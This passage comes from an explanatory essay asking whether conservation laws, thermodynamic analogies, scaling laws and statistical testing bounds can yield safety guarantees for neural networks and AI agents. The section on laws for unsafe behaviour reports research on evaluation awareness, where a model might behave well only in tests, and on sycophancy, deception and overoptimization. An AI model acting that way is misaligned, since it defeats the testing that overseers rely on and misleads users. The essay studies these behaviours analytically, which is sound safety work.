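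| Part of the network | Change that leaves the output the same | Conserved under gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities | Adding one number to all the weights from a given input | The sum of those weights |
| Batch normalization, which gives a neuron's signal a standard average and spread | Multiplying all the neuron's incoming weights by a positive number | The length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of squared weights) |
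| A neuron that replaces negative values with zero | Multiplying its incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number | The squared length of the incoming weights minus that of the outgoing weights |

Some symmetries of a network produce no conservation law. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) discusses a linear network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. Its eight weights have four independent continuous symmetries but only three independent conservation laws. The fourth symmetry rotates the weights on both sides of the hidden layer so that the two rotations cancel. A symmetry matches a conservation law only if the conserved quantity rises steadily as the symmetry moves the weights. A full rotation returns the weights to their starting values, so no quantity can rise throughout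 it.

Marcotte and colleagues showed how to count the conservation laws. A quantity is conserved if training can never push the weights in a direction that changes it. The number of laws is therefore the number of weights minus the number of independent directions in which training can move them, across all possible datasets. These include directions available only by alternating between datasets, just as a driver who cannot slide a car sideways can still work it into a parking space by moving back and forth. In the eight-weight network, training on a single dataset at a time can push the weights in four directions and alternating between datasets adds a fifth, which leaves three laws.

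Nguyen and Montúfar also found all the conservation laws of attention, the mechanism a language model uses to combine information from different words. An attention head uses one pair of weight matrices to compare words and another pair to pass information between them, and each pair has laws resembling the one for u and v. A head with 64 internal dimensions in a model 768 numbers wide has 4,160 laws and 196,608 weights, so the laws remove only about 2% of the directions in which the weights could otherwise move.

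Symmetric training data can sometimes add laws. Suppose a network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its dataset is unchanged by a 120° rotation in the plane of the two inputs. The average squared error then depends only on w₁² + w₂², so training shrinks both weights by the same proportion and the ratio w₁/w₂ stays constant. With ordinary data, the ratio would change. Gallev, Shahverdi and Flinth (2026), in *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks*, proved that such extra laws can arise with squared error in a class of networks that includes linear and polynomial ones. For the logistic loss, common in yes-or-no tasks, they proved that a finite symmetry of the data adds no laws from almost any starting point. Language models use a version of the logistic loss with many options instead of two, so this result is discouraging for finding extra laws there, although the theorem does not cover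 language models.

### What real training does to the laws

Gradient flow is an idealisation, and each departure from it affects the laws differently. In the two-weight network, a step of finite size multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²g², where η is the learning rate. Suppose the weights start at 2 and 1 and the only training example has input 1 and correct answer 6. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step moves the weights to 2.4 and 1.8, and u² − v², which gradient flow would keep constant, drops from 3 to 2.52. With a learning rate of 0.01, it drops only to 2.98.

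Developers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With weight decay of strength λ, u² − v² decays as e^(−2λt), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, it halves in about 35,000 steps.

Random batches alone do not break the conservation laws. Because the laws hold for every dataset, they hold for each batch, and infinitely small steps would still obey them as the batches changed. Noise matters only in combination with finite steps. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, can make an otherwise conserved quantity oscillate like a weight on a spring.

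These effects can combine to produce a new regularity. The gradient of weights that feed into batch normalization is always perpendicular to the weight vector, so every finite step lengthens the vector slightly, while weight decay shortens it. In Kunin and colleagues' simplest model, the two effects eventually balance, and the vector then turns by √(2ηλ) radians per step. At the settings above, this is about a quarter of a degree, regardless of the images.

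Kunin and colleagues tested their equations on VGG-16, an image network with millions of weights. The predicted curves matched the measured ones almost perfectly. The theory covers 12,751 combinations of weights in one version of the network, but only the sums of softmax weights can be forecast from the start, because the other equations require gradient sizes that have to be measured during training.

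The laws also depend on the training method. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. In its simplest idealisation, Adam moves every weight at the same speed. In the example, u − v then stays constant instead of u² − v², and the weights move from 2 and 1 to 3 and 2. The product is again 6, but it comes from a different pair of weights.

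Nguyen and Montúfar tracked the attention laws in a small language model trained on Shakespeare for 20,000 steps, with plain random batches and no weight decay. They compared each conserved difference with the corresponding sum, which is not conserved. Most of the differences drifted less than the sums, but in parts of two layers this held only for the first 5,000 steps. Meanwhile, the model's output changed from random characters to recognisable words laid out as dialogue, even though many of the conserved quantities changed relatively little.

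### Can a conservation law limit what a network learns?

Raising u by 10% and lowering v to match leaves the product uv the same but changes u² − v². Nguyen and Montúfar's results imply that, for every conservation law that holds for all datasets, the change in weights that raises the conserved quantity fastest leaves the loss unchanged on every dataset. For common losses, this means the function is unchanged too. Conversely, the gradient from any dataset moves the weights in a direction that leaves the conserved quantity unchanged. Fixing its value therefore rules out no small change that training could otherwise make to the function, except perhaps at degenerate points such as u = v = 0.

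Larger restrictions seem to need special starting points, such as the equal weights above. Gallev and colleagues cite another example from earlier research. Under suitable assumptions about the architecture, gradient flow keeps a network symmetric if it starts out exactly symmetric and the training data have the same symmetry. For example, a network that treated every picture and its mirror image alike would continue to do so. This limits the network's behaviour, but the limit fails if either the starting weights or the data are slightly asymmetric.

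Conserved quantities can still influence which of several solutions training reaches. Suppose a network outputs u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂, and its only training example has inputs 2 and 1 and correct answer 5. Many pairs of products fit this example. Two versions of the network both start with v₁ = v₂ = 0 but have different values of u:

| Starting value of u₁ and u₂ | Conserved value of each u² − v² | Final products u₁v₁ and u₂v₂ | Output for new inputs 0 and 1 |
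|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 2.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.46 and 0.08 | 0.08 |

Both networks fit the example perfectly, but their outputs on the new inputs differ by a factor of more than 12. Each product p changes at a speed proportional to its input times √(c² + 4p²), where c is the conserved value. When c is large, the square root hardly changes, so the products grow in the same ratio as the inputs. When c is small, a larger product also grows faster, so the ratio of the first product to the second exceeds the ratio of their inputs. These are again the lazy and feature-learning regimes, respectively, here in a network with four weights.

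Marcotte and colleagues call conservation laws a "weak" form of implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to favour some solutions over others. The word fits because the bias depends on the data as well as on the conserved values. With different examples, either network could learn any pair of products.

In larger networks the laws may not determine the final weights. Nguyen and Montúfar worked this out for the eight-weight network when it learns to multiply its inputs by a constant. The laws fix how strongly each layer stretches its inputs in different directions, but they leave a family of possible final weights, related by rotation or reflection, that all compute the same function.

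### Temperature, pressure and volume

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a network on random batches of data. If the learning rate stays fixed, the weights usually keep moving, somewhat like molecules in a gas, and the loss levels off above its minimum. With a higher learning rate, it levels off at a higher value.

Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, proposed that SGD in this steady state minimises a free energy,

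F = U − TS

where U is the average training loss, S is the entropy of the distribution of weights, and T is a temperature that rises with the learning rate. At zero temperature, minimising F would mean simply minimising the loss. At higher temperatures, a wider spread of weights compensates for a higher loss.

They trained small image networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, for 1.6 million steps at each of many learning rates. They estimated entropy from the distances between 1,000 sets of weights from the training path, then calculated temperature as dU/dS, the rise in loss per unit of entropy from one learning rate to the next. Defining temperature this way guarantees that the free energy is at its minimum, so the real test was whether each learning rate over a wide range had a single temperature, and whether that temperature rose steadily with the learning rate.

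It did for a network too small to fit all the images. A larger network behaved similarly at moderate learning rates, but at low ones its temperature fell towards zero as training went on. If a network can fit every image, each image's gradient vanishes at the minimum, so nothing keeps the weights moving. In a smaller network, the gradients from different images still point in different directions at the minimum, which keeps the weights moving.

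The evidence is narrow. Sadrtdinov and colleagues varied only the learning rate, left out the most extreme rates and smoothed the remaining measurements. They used neither momentum nor Adam, and they warn that their entropy estimate may be biased because the weights have so many dimensions.

Several of the same researchers then added pressure and volume. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics...*, studied networks whose output depends on the direction of the weight vector but not on its length, r. They used these variables:

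- pressure, p, is the strength of weight decay;
- volume, V, is r²/2;
- temperature, T, depends on the learning rate and the noise in the gradients, and in ordinary training on weight decay too.

Noise lengthens the weight vector and weight decay shortens it. At the length where they balance,

pV = RT

which has the form of the ideal gas law. R is half of one less than the number of weights. With a fixed learning rate, making weight decay 16 times as strong halves r. Pressure is then 16 times as high, volume a quarter of what it was, and temperature 4 times as high, so the equation still balances.

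They checked this on a slimmed-down version of ResNet-18, an image network, with 43,692 weights. The measured lengths followed the prediction except at high learning rates and strong weight decay. They also tested a Maxwell relation, one of the equations of thermodynamics that connect changes in entropy to changes in other variables. In ordinary training, the relation is

∂S/∂(log η) − ∂S/∂(log λ) = R

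The two sides agreed to within about 3%, after the researchers had smoothed the noisy entropy estimates.

This result is weaker evidence for a thermodynamic theory than it looks, because the Maxwell relation also follows from two simpler facts that don't depend on treating the network as a gas. The spread of the weights' directions depends only on the product ηλ, so it cancels out of the left side. The remaining term comes from the length of the weight vector, which varies with the fourth root of η/λ. Two more distinctive predictions, about the minimum of the free energy and processes without heat flow, held in a simulation with three weights. They could not be checked in the real network because its energy function is unknown and is no longer simply the loss. The noise level also varied with the training settings, although the theory treats it as constant.

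A more basic limitation for safety is that volume measures the length of the weight vector, which by assumption has no effect on the network's output. An engineer could know the network's pressure and volume exactly without knowing how it responds to an image. Temperature is more informative because it affects the average loss, but the engineer could not tell from it which mistakes make up that average.

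### Do AI agents reach equilibrium?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a series of steps, often with a memory and other software. An equation of state for its behaviour would describe its outputs directly. Song, Cao and colleagues looked for such an equation in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (2025). They treated each intermediate result as a state and measured how often the agent moved from one state to another.

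Detailed balance is a property of physical systems in equilibrium. It means that each step happens as often as its reverse, so the system has no tendency to go round in circles. If it holds, every state f has a potential V(f), like a height on a landscape, and

log [P(f → g) / P(g → f)] = V(f) − V(g)

in suitable units. The heights around a loop must add up to no change, so going round any loop in one direction has to be exactly as probable as going round it in the other.

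In the first experiment, Song and colleagues gave a model a word whose letters add up to 100 when A counts as 1 and Z as 26, and asked for another such word. Each of three models made 20,000 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 5 valid words and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13, too few for a direct test. GPT-5 Nano produced 645. The researchers found 140 sets of three words with measured transitions between every pair, and the probabilities of going round a set in each direction agreed within the margin of error.

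The second agent used several language models to search for formulas that fit data. It visited 7,484 states over 50,228 steps. Song and colleagues estimated a potential for each state, and the differences in potential correlated at 0.92 with the logarithms of the measured ratios. They then found an explicit formula for the potential, with 49 parameters. According to this formula, only 69.6% of the 9,769 transitions with a probability above 5% lowered the potential.

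These results are suggestive, but the tests favour detailed balance in two ways. A set of three words counts only if the model moved in both directions between every pair, which excludes one-way steps, the clearest violations. The correlation compares the potential with the same transitions used to estimate it, so it does not measure how well the potential predicts new ones.

If detailed balance held for an agent, then in the long run it would visit a state about 1,100 times less often than one whose potential was 7 units lower. This could help estimate how often the agent would do something harmful, but it couldn't guarantee that the agent never would. A new prompt or tool could also change the potential. And a low potential shows only that the models favour a state. Song and colleagues note that the formulas their models favoured did not necessarily fit the data better.

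Detailed balance also requires that an agent can reverse any step between states it keeps visiting. An agent that proposes words can always return to an earlier one, but an agent cannot undo publishing a password. Irreversible actions like this are often the most dangerous, and an equilibrium theory does not cover them.

### Quantities that change in one direction

The training loss is monotone under gradient flow. Because the weights move directly against the gradient,

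dL/dt = −|∇L|²

which is never positive. The loss therefore cannot rise, and training cannot return to weights it has left. In this respect the loss resembles entropy, with the direction reversed.

A falling loss does exclude some behaviour. If training has reduced the average loss on a million examples to 0.001, and no example's loss can be negative, no example has a loss above 1,000. But that limit is far too high to be useful, and it does not cover requests outside those examples.

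The loss can also rise in real training. In the earlier example of a one-weight network with loss (2w − 6)², a learning rate of 0.3 takes w from 1 to 5.8 in one step, and the loss rises from 16 to about 31. Large networks often train at the edge of stability, where the loss goes up and down from step to step while falling overall. Developers can also change the loss itself by training on new data, as researchers did when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code.

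The comparison with entropy also fails because Lieb and Yngvason's theory depends on changes that nobody can undo. Anyone who has kept a copy of a network's earlier weights can undo all later training by loading that copy.

A stronger monotone law comes from information theory. Suppose a source X influences some data Y, and a system produces Z from Y without any other access to X. The data processing inequality states that

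I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the measure that appeared in the second law for Maxwell's demon. Processing can lose information about the source but cannot add any. No program, however intelligent, could therefore extract more than 0.53 bits from one reading of the 90% accurate switch sensor described earlier.

This does limit behaviour. Suppose someone picks a 40-bit key at random, and an AI system receives a 10-bit hint but nothing else that depends on the key. By a closely related counting argument, the system's chance of guessing the key in one attempt is at most 2¹⁰/2⁴⁰, or about one in a billion. This bound holds for any network and any training method, much as Carnot's limit holds for any heat engine.

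Its weak point is that it holds only if the system has no other access to the source. A system that can try keys on the lock gets new information from each failure, and one that can search the owner's email no longer needs the hint. Developers who remove dangerous information from training data face a similar problem, because the chemistry that remains may contain enough information for a model to work out a missing recipe.

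The inequality also does not measure how hard information is to use. A large number determines its prime factors, so a computer that finds them adds no information, but the factors may make it possible to break a code that the number alone would not. Much of the danger from a capable model could similarly come from turning scattered public facts into a workable plan without adding information. Some harmful actions, such as deleting the file that contains the key, don't require knowing any secret.

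## Can scaling laws serve as the gas laws of trained networks?

We can learn little about what a network does from the quantities that training conserves. But physicists also relied on laws that they had fitted to measurements. In 1662 Robert Boyle published measurements of air trapped in a bent glass tube, showing that halving the air's volume doubled its pressure. Physicists explained this by the motion of molecules only much later. AI researchers have likewise measured the loss of language models and found a similarly simple relation, called a scaling law.

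### One formula, two sets of constants

The most widely used scaling law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of weights (also called parameters), and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data.

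Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula in 2022, after training more than 400 models. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce the fit. They read each model's loss from the colour of its dot in a published chart and recovered 240 usable points.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
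| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 (1,293.23) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

Hoffmann's team used its results to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and about 20 training tokens per weight, or 1.4 trillion in all. The two sets of constants predict these losses:

- Hoffmann: 1.6934 + 0.0852 + 0.1423 = 1.9209
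- Besiroglu: 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

The predicted losses differ by less than 3%, but the gap grows with more weights and data. For a model with ten times as many weights and ten times as much data, the predictions are 1.81 and 1.89. The first is slightly below 1.817, the lowest loss any model could reach according to the corrected constants.

For a fixed amount of computing, the original fit also implies that developers should use about 70 tokens per weight, while the corrected fit implies about 20. Hoffmann's team chose about 20 for Chinchilla because its two other methods of analysis pointed to that ratio.

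Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. Hoffmann's team averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early. Their paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The early stop also made the results look far too certain. Hoffmann's team gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that determines how fast models should grow with computing power, but a range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

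An earlier law had misled developers more seriously. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls predictably with scale over many orders of magnitude, and concluded that models should grow much faster than their training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts that developers consequently trained early language models on too little data. Hoffmann's team found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. Later researchers attributed the disagreement to choices such as how to count parameters and how carefully to tune small models.

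### What each law holds fixed

Boyle's law holds for a fixed amount of gas at a fixed temperature. If either changes, an engineer can calculate the new constant (pressure times volume), and at low pressure the calculation is the same for air, helium and carbon dioxide.

A scaling law holds much more fixed than a gas law does, including the training text, the way it is split into tokens, the type of network and the training method. When one of these changes, nobody can yet calculate the new constants, so researchers have to train more models and fit the formula again. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports a fitted constant E of 1.86 for Wikipedia text and 1.37 for Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written educational text.

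The constants also depend on which training runs are used for the fit. In the same work, A for Wikipedia was about 4.3 million with one selection of runs and 239 with another. If every model gets the same number of tokens per weight, N and D rise together, and the fit cannot separate their effects. Such a fit may still predict well for other models with that ratio, but it becomes unreliable at different ratios.

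Hoffmann's models covered a wide range by Boyle's standards, varying about 230-fold in weights and 100-fold in data, whereas Boyle compressed air to a quarter of its volume in his best-known experiment. But developers regularly train models beyond the range they have tested. Chinchilla had about four times as many weights as the largest model used to fit the formula, and nearly three times as much data.

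The law also breaks down when models have too little training data. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five of the models they recovered from their fit. These had fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight, and some had losses up to 70% higher than other models trained with similar computing power. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) likewise leaves out the runs with the least data, because they do not yet follow the power law.

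Even within the range, the law appears only if researchers tune each model well. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 to 34 million weights with many combinations of settings. When they chose the best of 4 or 16 combinations at each size, they could not find a usable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models were easier to tune. The share of combinations that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million weights to 28.1% at 134 million.

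The law therefore describes only the best models people know how to train at each size. Carnot's bound also describes the best engine, but he had an argument that no engine could do better. There is no such argument for a scaling law, and someone with better data or a better design can beat it.

### The edge of stability

Another regularity concerns the sharpness of the loss, which is its largest curvature in any direction. Sharpness explains why the one-weight network with loss (2w − 6)² settled at a learning rate of 0.1 but overshot at 0.3. This loss has a curvature of 8, so each training step multiplies the distance from the best weight by 1 − 8η, where η is the learning rate. That distance grows once η exceeds 0.25, where the curvature equals 2/η.

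In a large network the sharpness changes during training. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network on small photographs, using all the training data at every step. The sharpness rose to about 2/η and then hovered there. With a learning rate η of 0.01, for example, it would hover near 200.

A real network can keep training past that point, unlike the one-weight example, because its curvature varies from place to place. As the weights begin to oscillate, they drift towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness and reduces the oscillation. The smooth equation with a curvature penalty, mentioned earlier, describes this effect. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists have not yet fully extended the equation to random batches or to methods such as Adam, and nobody has a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

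An engineer can thus set sharpness, a macroscopic quantity, by choosing the learning rate, but sharpness is a poor guide to behaviour. Huang and Deng point out that the weight rescalings described earlier can change the curvature by any amount without changing the output.

### Loss curves with one shape

Scaling laws usually describe the loss at the end of training. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that the loss also follows a regular pattern throughout training. They subtracted the part of the loss that no model could remove, then rescaled each model's curve so that the amount of training and the remaining loss both equaled 1 at the end. The curves for models of different sizes then matched almost exactly.

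The scaling law helps explain why. If training lasts for t tokens and the model has p weights, the removable loss is roughly t^(−μ) + p^(−ν), in suitable units. The best use of computing power keeps the two terms in a fixed ratio, r = ν/μ. After a fraction x of training, the rescaled loss is

ℓ(x) = (r x^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1)

Model size cancels out. If both exponents were one third, for example, then an eighth of the way through training, every model's removable loss would be 1.5 times its final value. Gases show a similar regularity when physicists divide pressure, volume and temperature by their values at each gas's critical point.

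This formula applies when the learning rate is constant. When Qiu and colleagues gradually lowered the learning rate to zero, the curves had a different shape but matched each other even more closely. For much of training, the differences between models were smaller than the differences between repeated runs of one model. A simple model of training noise accounts for this, because dividing each curve by its own final loss cancels much of the random variation in that run.

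A mismatch between the curves can reveal mistakes in training. When the researchers used the same learning rate for every network instead of adjusting it for width, the curves separated even at small sizes, where the final losses were nearly identical. A developer could use this to notice early that a large run is going wrong. But the evidence comes from small models. The networks built like language models had 10 to 80 million weights and learned to predict chess moves or the contents of small images.

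### Why a power law?

In Boyle's law the exponent has a simple explanation. Twice as many molecules in the same space hit the wall twice as often. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the exponents in scaling laws:

- **The dimension of the data.** If a network divides its possible inputs into regions and learns one answer for each, it needs many more regions in higher dimensions. Halving their width takes 4 times as many in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten, so the error falls slowly as the network grows.
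- **The frequency of skills.** If training text calls on countless separate skills, a network may learn the most common ones first. When the usefulness of skills falls off as a power law, so does the loss from those it has not yet learned.
- **Crowding.** A network may represent more features than it has dimensions to hold them. They then interfere with one another, and wider networks reduce the interference.

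All three can produce power laws, so finding a power law does not show which is right. A stronger test is to calculate the exponent from measurements of the data and network made beforehand. Simon and colleagues write that no theory can yet do this robustly across realistic settings, although recent work has made some progress. The exponents may also depend on the network's design and the training method.

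Without an explanation of why a scaling law holds, developers cannot tell in advance where it will stop holding, or whether it will apply to a language model a thousand times larger than today's. Physicists can estimate the limits of Boyle's law, even for a gas they have not compressed, because they know it begins to fail when a gas is so dense that its molecules take up much of the space or attract one another appreciably.

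### The price of average-case predictions

Simon and colleagues propose a "learning mechanics" that would turn such regularities into a theory. They compare scaling laws and the edge of stability to the laws of Boyle, Kepler and Hooke, which people also found by measurement before they could explain them. Their other evidence comes from simple, exactly solvable networks, infinite limits, rules for choosing training settings, and patterns that recur across different networks. They list ten open problems, including how to predict exponents, and expect them to be solvable within a decade. They caution that most macroscopic quantities do not seem to follow any simple law.

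They have good reason to prefer average-case predictions. An older branch of theory provided worst-case guarantees for simple learning systems, but large networks perform far better than those guarantees imply. A bound that allows a network to fail almost completely is little help in predicting how well it will work.

The drawback, as already noted, is that an average loss can hide a rare failure. If a model's loss is 20 instead of 2 on one dangerous request in a million, its average loss rises by only 0.000018. The standard error of E in the corrected scaling law is more than 1,600 times that increase, so confirming the law's prediction would give a developer no evidence about those requests.

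Structural engineers start from averages too, but they also measure how much the strength of metal varies and design for the low end of that range. A theory of learning could similarly help with safety if it predicted how much a model's behaviour varies, as well as its average. Even then, the prediction would apply to a stated mix of requests, and an attacker would choose a different mix. Simon and colleagues want their theory to provide rigorous foundations for AI safety work, but they do not expect it to do everything, and they place it furthest from the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals, which they compare to psychology.

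### From loss to abilities

A safety claim usually concerns what a model can or will do, so the loss is useful only if it predicts that. Researchers usually predict a large model's loss from smaller models, then use a second curve to convert loss into accuracy on a test. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that a common version of this method assumes that average loss contains everything needed to predict every test result, and that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve.

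In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study. Accuracy improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, accuracy declined, moved up and down, jumped suddenly, was too noisy to follow or showed no trend. The results also depended on the text used to measure loss. On a test of conversational questions, one training collection looked better than another with loss measured on web text, but worse with loss measured on computer code.

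Results also differed between laboratories. Accuracy on a test of common sense went up and down in one group's models but improved steadily in another's, although the groups used some of the same training data. The groups had formatted the test differently and offered different numbers of answer choices.

A more optimistic result came from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and related accuracy directly to the computing power used in training, C:

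−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, adjusted on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. If α were 0.3, for example, ten times as much computing power would raise Q from 50% to about 71%. The researchers trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion weights. They fitted the law to the smaller runs, then used it to predict accuracy on 12 tests for runs with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The average error was 2 percentage points. The largest error, 5.6 points, was on school mathematics problems.

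The two results are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues used one training method, extrapolated less than sevenfold and fitted the law only to runs that scored at least five points above chance. Lourie, Hu and Cho included tests on which small models had not yet made any progress. Abilities can therefore be predictable under controlled conditions, but developers have to establish this separately for each test.

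Controlling the training data seems to matter most. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that, on each test, models with 14 to 600 million weights fell on a single curve of accuracy against loss. Lourie and colleagues rely on a similar 2025 finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their size or design. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 counterexample in which models with identical loss differed substantially on tests.

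Predictions also have to account for the further training that most models receive before release. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 models, many of which had received further training. For each amount of computing power, they estimated the accuracy that only the top 2% of models exceed. This estimate is closer to what a safety engineer needs than an average would be, because it describes what skilled people can get out of a given amount of initial training.

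On four of six tests, a curve fitted to older models also worked for the next generation. Between 96% and 100% of the newer models scored below it, close to the intended 98%. In mathematics, the curve kept rising as developers found better methods, so regulators who used computing power to limit mathematical ability would have to keep lowering the threshold. Zhang and colleagues add that a new kind of training could raise any of the curves.

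### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities are absent in small language models and appear abruptly in larger ones. If so, researchers could not predict these abilities by testing small models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. A score that gives credit only for a perfect answer can jump even when the model improves steadily, as in the ten-step task described earlier.

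Later evidence supports parts of both views. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) describes earlier findings that accuracy can stay at chance until the loss falls below some threshold. The paper itself finds that loss on a test is more stable than accuracy. Lourie, Hu and Cho cite work from 2025 in which some jumps remained even after researchers changed the scoring method. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power, but performance on individual problems did not always improve with scale.

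A smoother score helps people forecast an ability, but the ability is just as sudden for those affected. A burglar who must get past ten locks but can only get past nine steals nothing, so developers also need an all-or-nothing score, which may be the right measure of harm.

### Laws for unsafe behaviour

Researchers have begun to look for laws that describe unsafe behaviour directly. One property they have studied is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use, which might let it behave well only in tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this ability scales predictably with model size. The study covered 15 models from four families, with 0.27 billion to 70 billion weights. It excluded the Qwen family, whose results the researchers considered anomalous.

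That exclusion turned out to matter, because *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) includes Qwen 2.5 and finds no simple power law. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish tests from ordinary use from a model's internal activity. A classifier score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Family | Score at each size (billions of weights) |
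|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.711 (0.5), 0.792 (3), 0.690 (7), 0.754 (14), 0.730 (32) |
| Gemma 2 | 0.756 (2), 0.660 (9), 0.586 (27) |

The score rises and falls with size in Qwen but only falls in Gemma. The earlier law would have predicted the wrong trend in awareness for a larger Gemma 2 model.

There is less evidence on other behaviour. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews work on deception and on misalignment that emerges from narrow training, and notes that none of the main studies varied model size in a controlled way. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so an apparent effect of size in a comparison of released models may come from the data. The smoothest laws so far concern overoptimization, in which a model's score on an imperfect measure of quality keeps rising while its real quality falls.

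Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, seems to increase with model size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites an experiment with images in which the rate rose from 72.4% in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to 95.3% in one with 72 billion. Another failure, reliance on language shortcuts, fell from 27.5% to 4.7% over the same range. Two sizes are too few to establish a scaling law for either failure. Earlier researchers reduced sycophancy with little effort by training models on artificial examples. A curve fitted before such training would no longer apply after it, even though the number of weights had not changed.

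## Which guarantees about AI already hold without looking inside the model?

Nobody has proved that scaling laws must hold, so they could fail for the next model. But statisticians have proved a few guarantees that hold for any model, because the proofs use only its inputs and outputs. The simplest comes from counting successful tests.

### After a thousand clean tests

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests, and a tester tries n requests drawn independently from the same source. The chance that all n go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean record very unlikely, so the tester can rule out every p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest failure rate left is

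p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. Engineers use the same calculation when they break 299 samples of an alloy to find a strength that 99% of the alloy exceeds. For a model that answers a million requests a day, a failure rate below 0.3% could still mean up to 3,000 failures a day.

The bound is easy to misuse. If a tester writes 100 versions of each of ten requests and the model treats all versions of a request alike, the 1,000 tests count as only ten, and the bound is 26%. The requests must also resemble those in real use, and graders must recognise the failures. If they notice only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

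The count also restarts whenever developers change the model, even to fix a fault. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examined whether engineers could avoid restarting the count by extrapolating from a program's past improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed its first six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program safe enough for an aircraft, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

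### How long would it take to test for one failure in a billion hours?

Critical aircraft systems have to be extremely reliable, with failure rates of around 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the 3/n rule, supporting such a rate takes about 3 × 10⁹ hours of testing without a failure, which is also about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli used a standard ten times as strict, a probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour flight, and calculated how long engineers should expect to wait for the first failure:

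| Copies on test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They showed that someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees it run for t hours without failing should give only even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. Littlewood's later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but acknowledges that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

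The outlook is somewhat better for AI models, because developers can copy them cheaply and test them faster than people use them. If a model takes ten seconds to answer a request, 100,000 copies could answer three billion requests in about three and a half days. Judging the answers is harder. An automated grader that raised a false alarm once in 10,000 answers would leave people with 300,000 false alarms to check. Testers would also struggle to find three billion independent requests that resemble future use.

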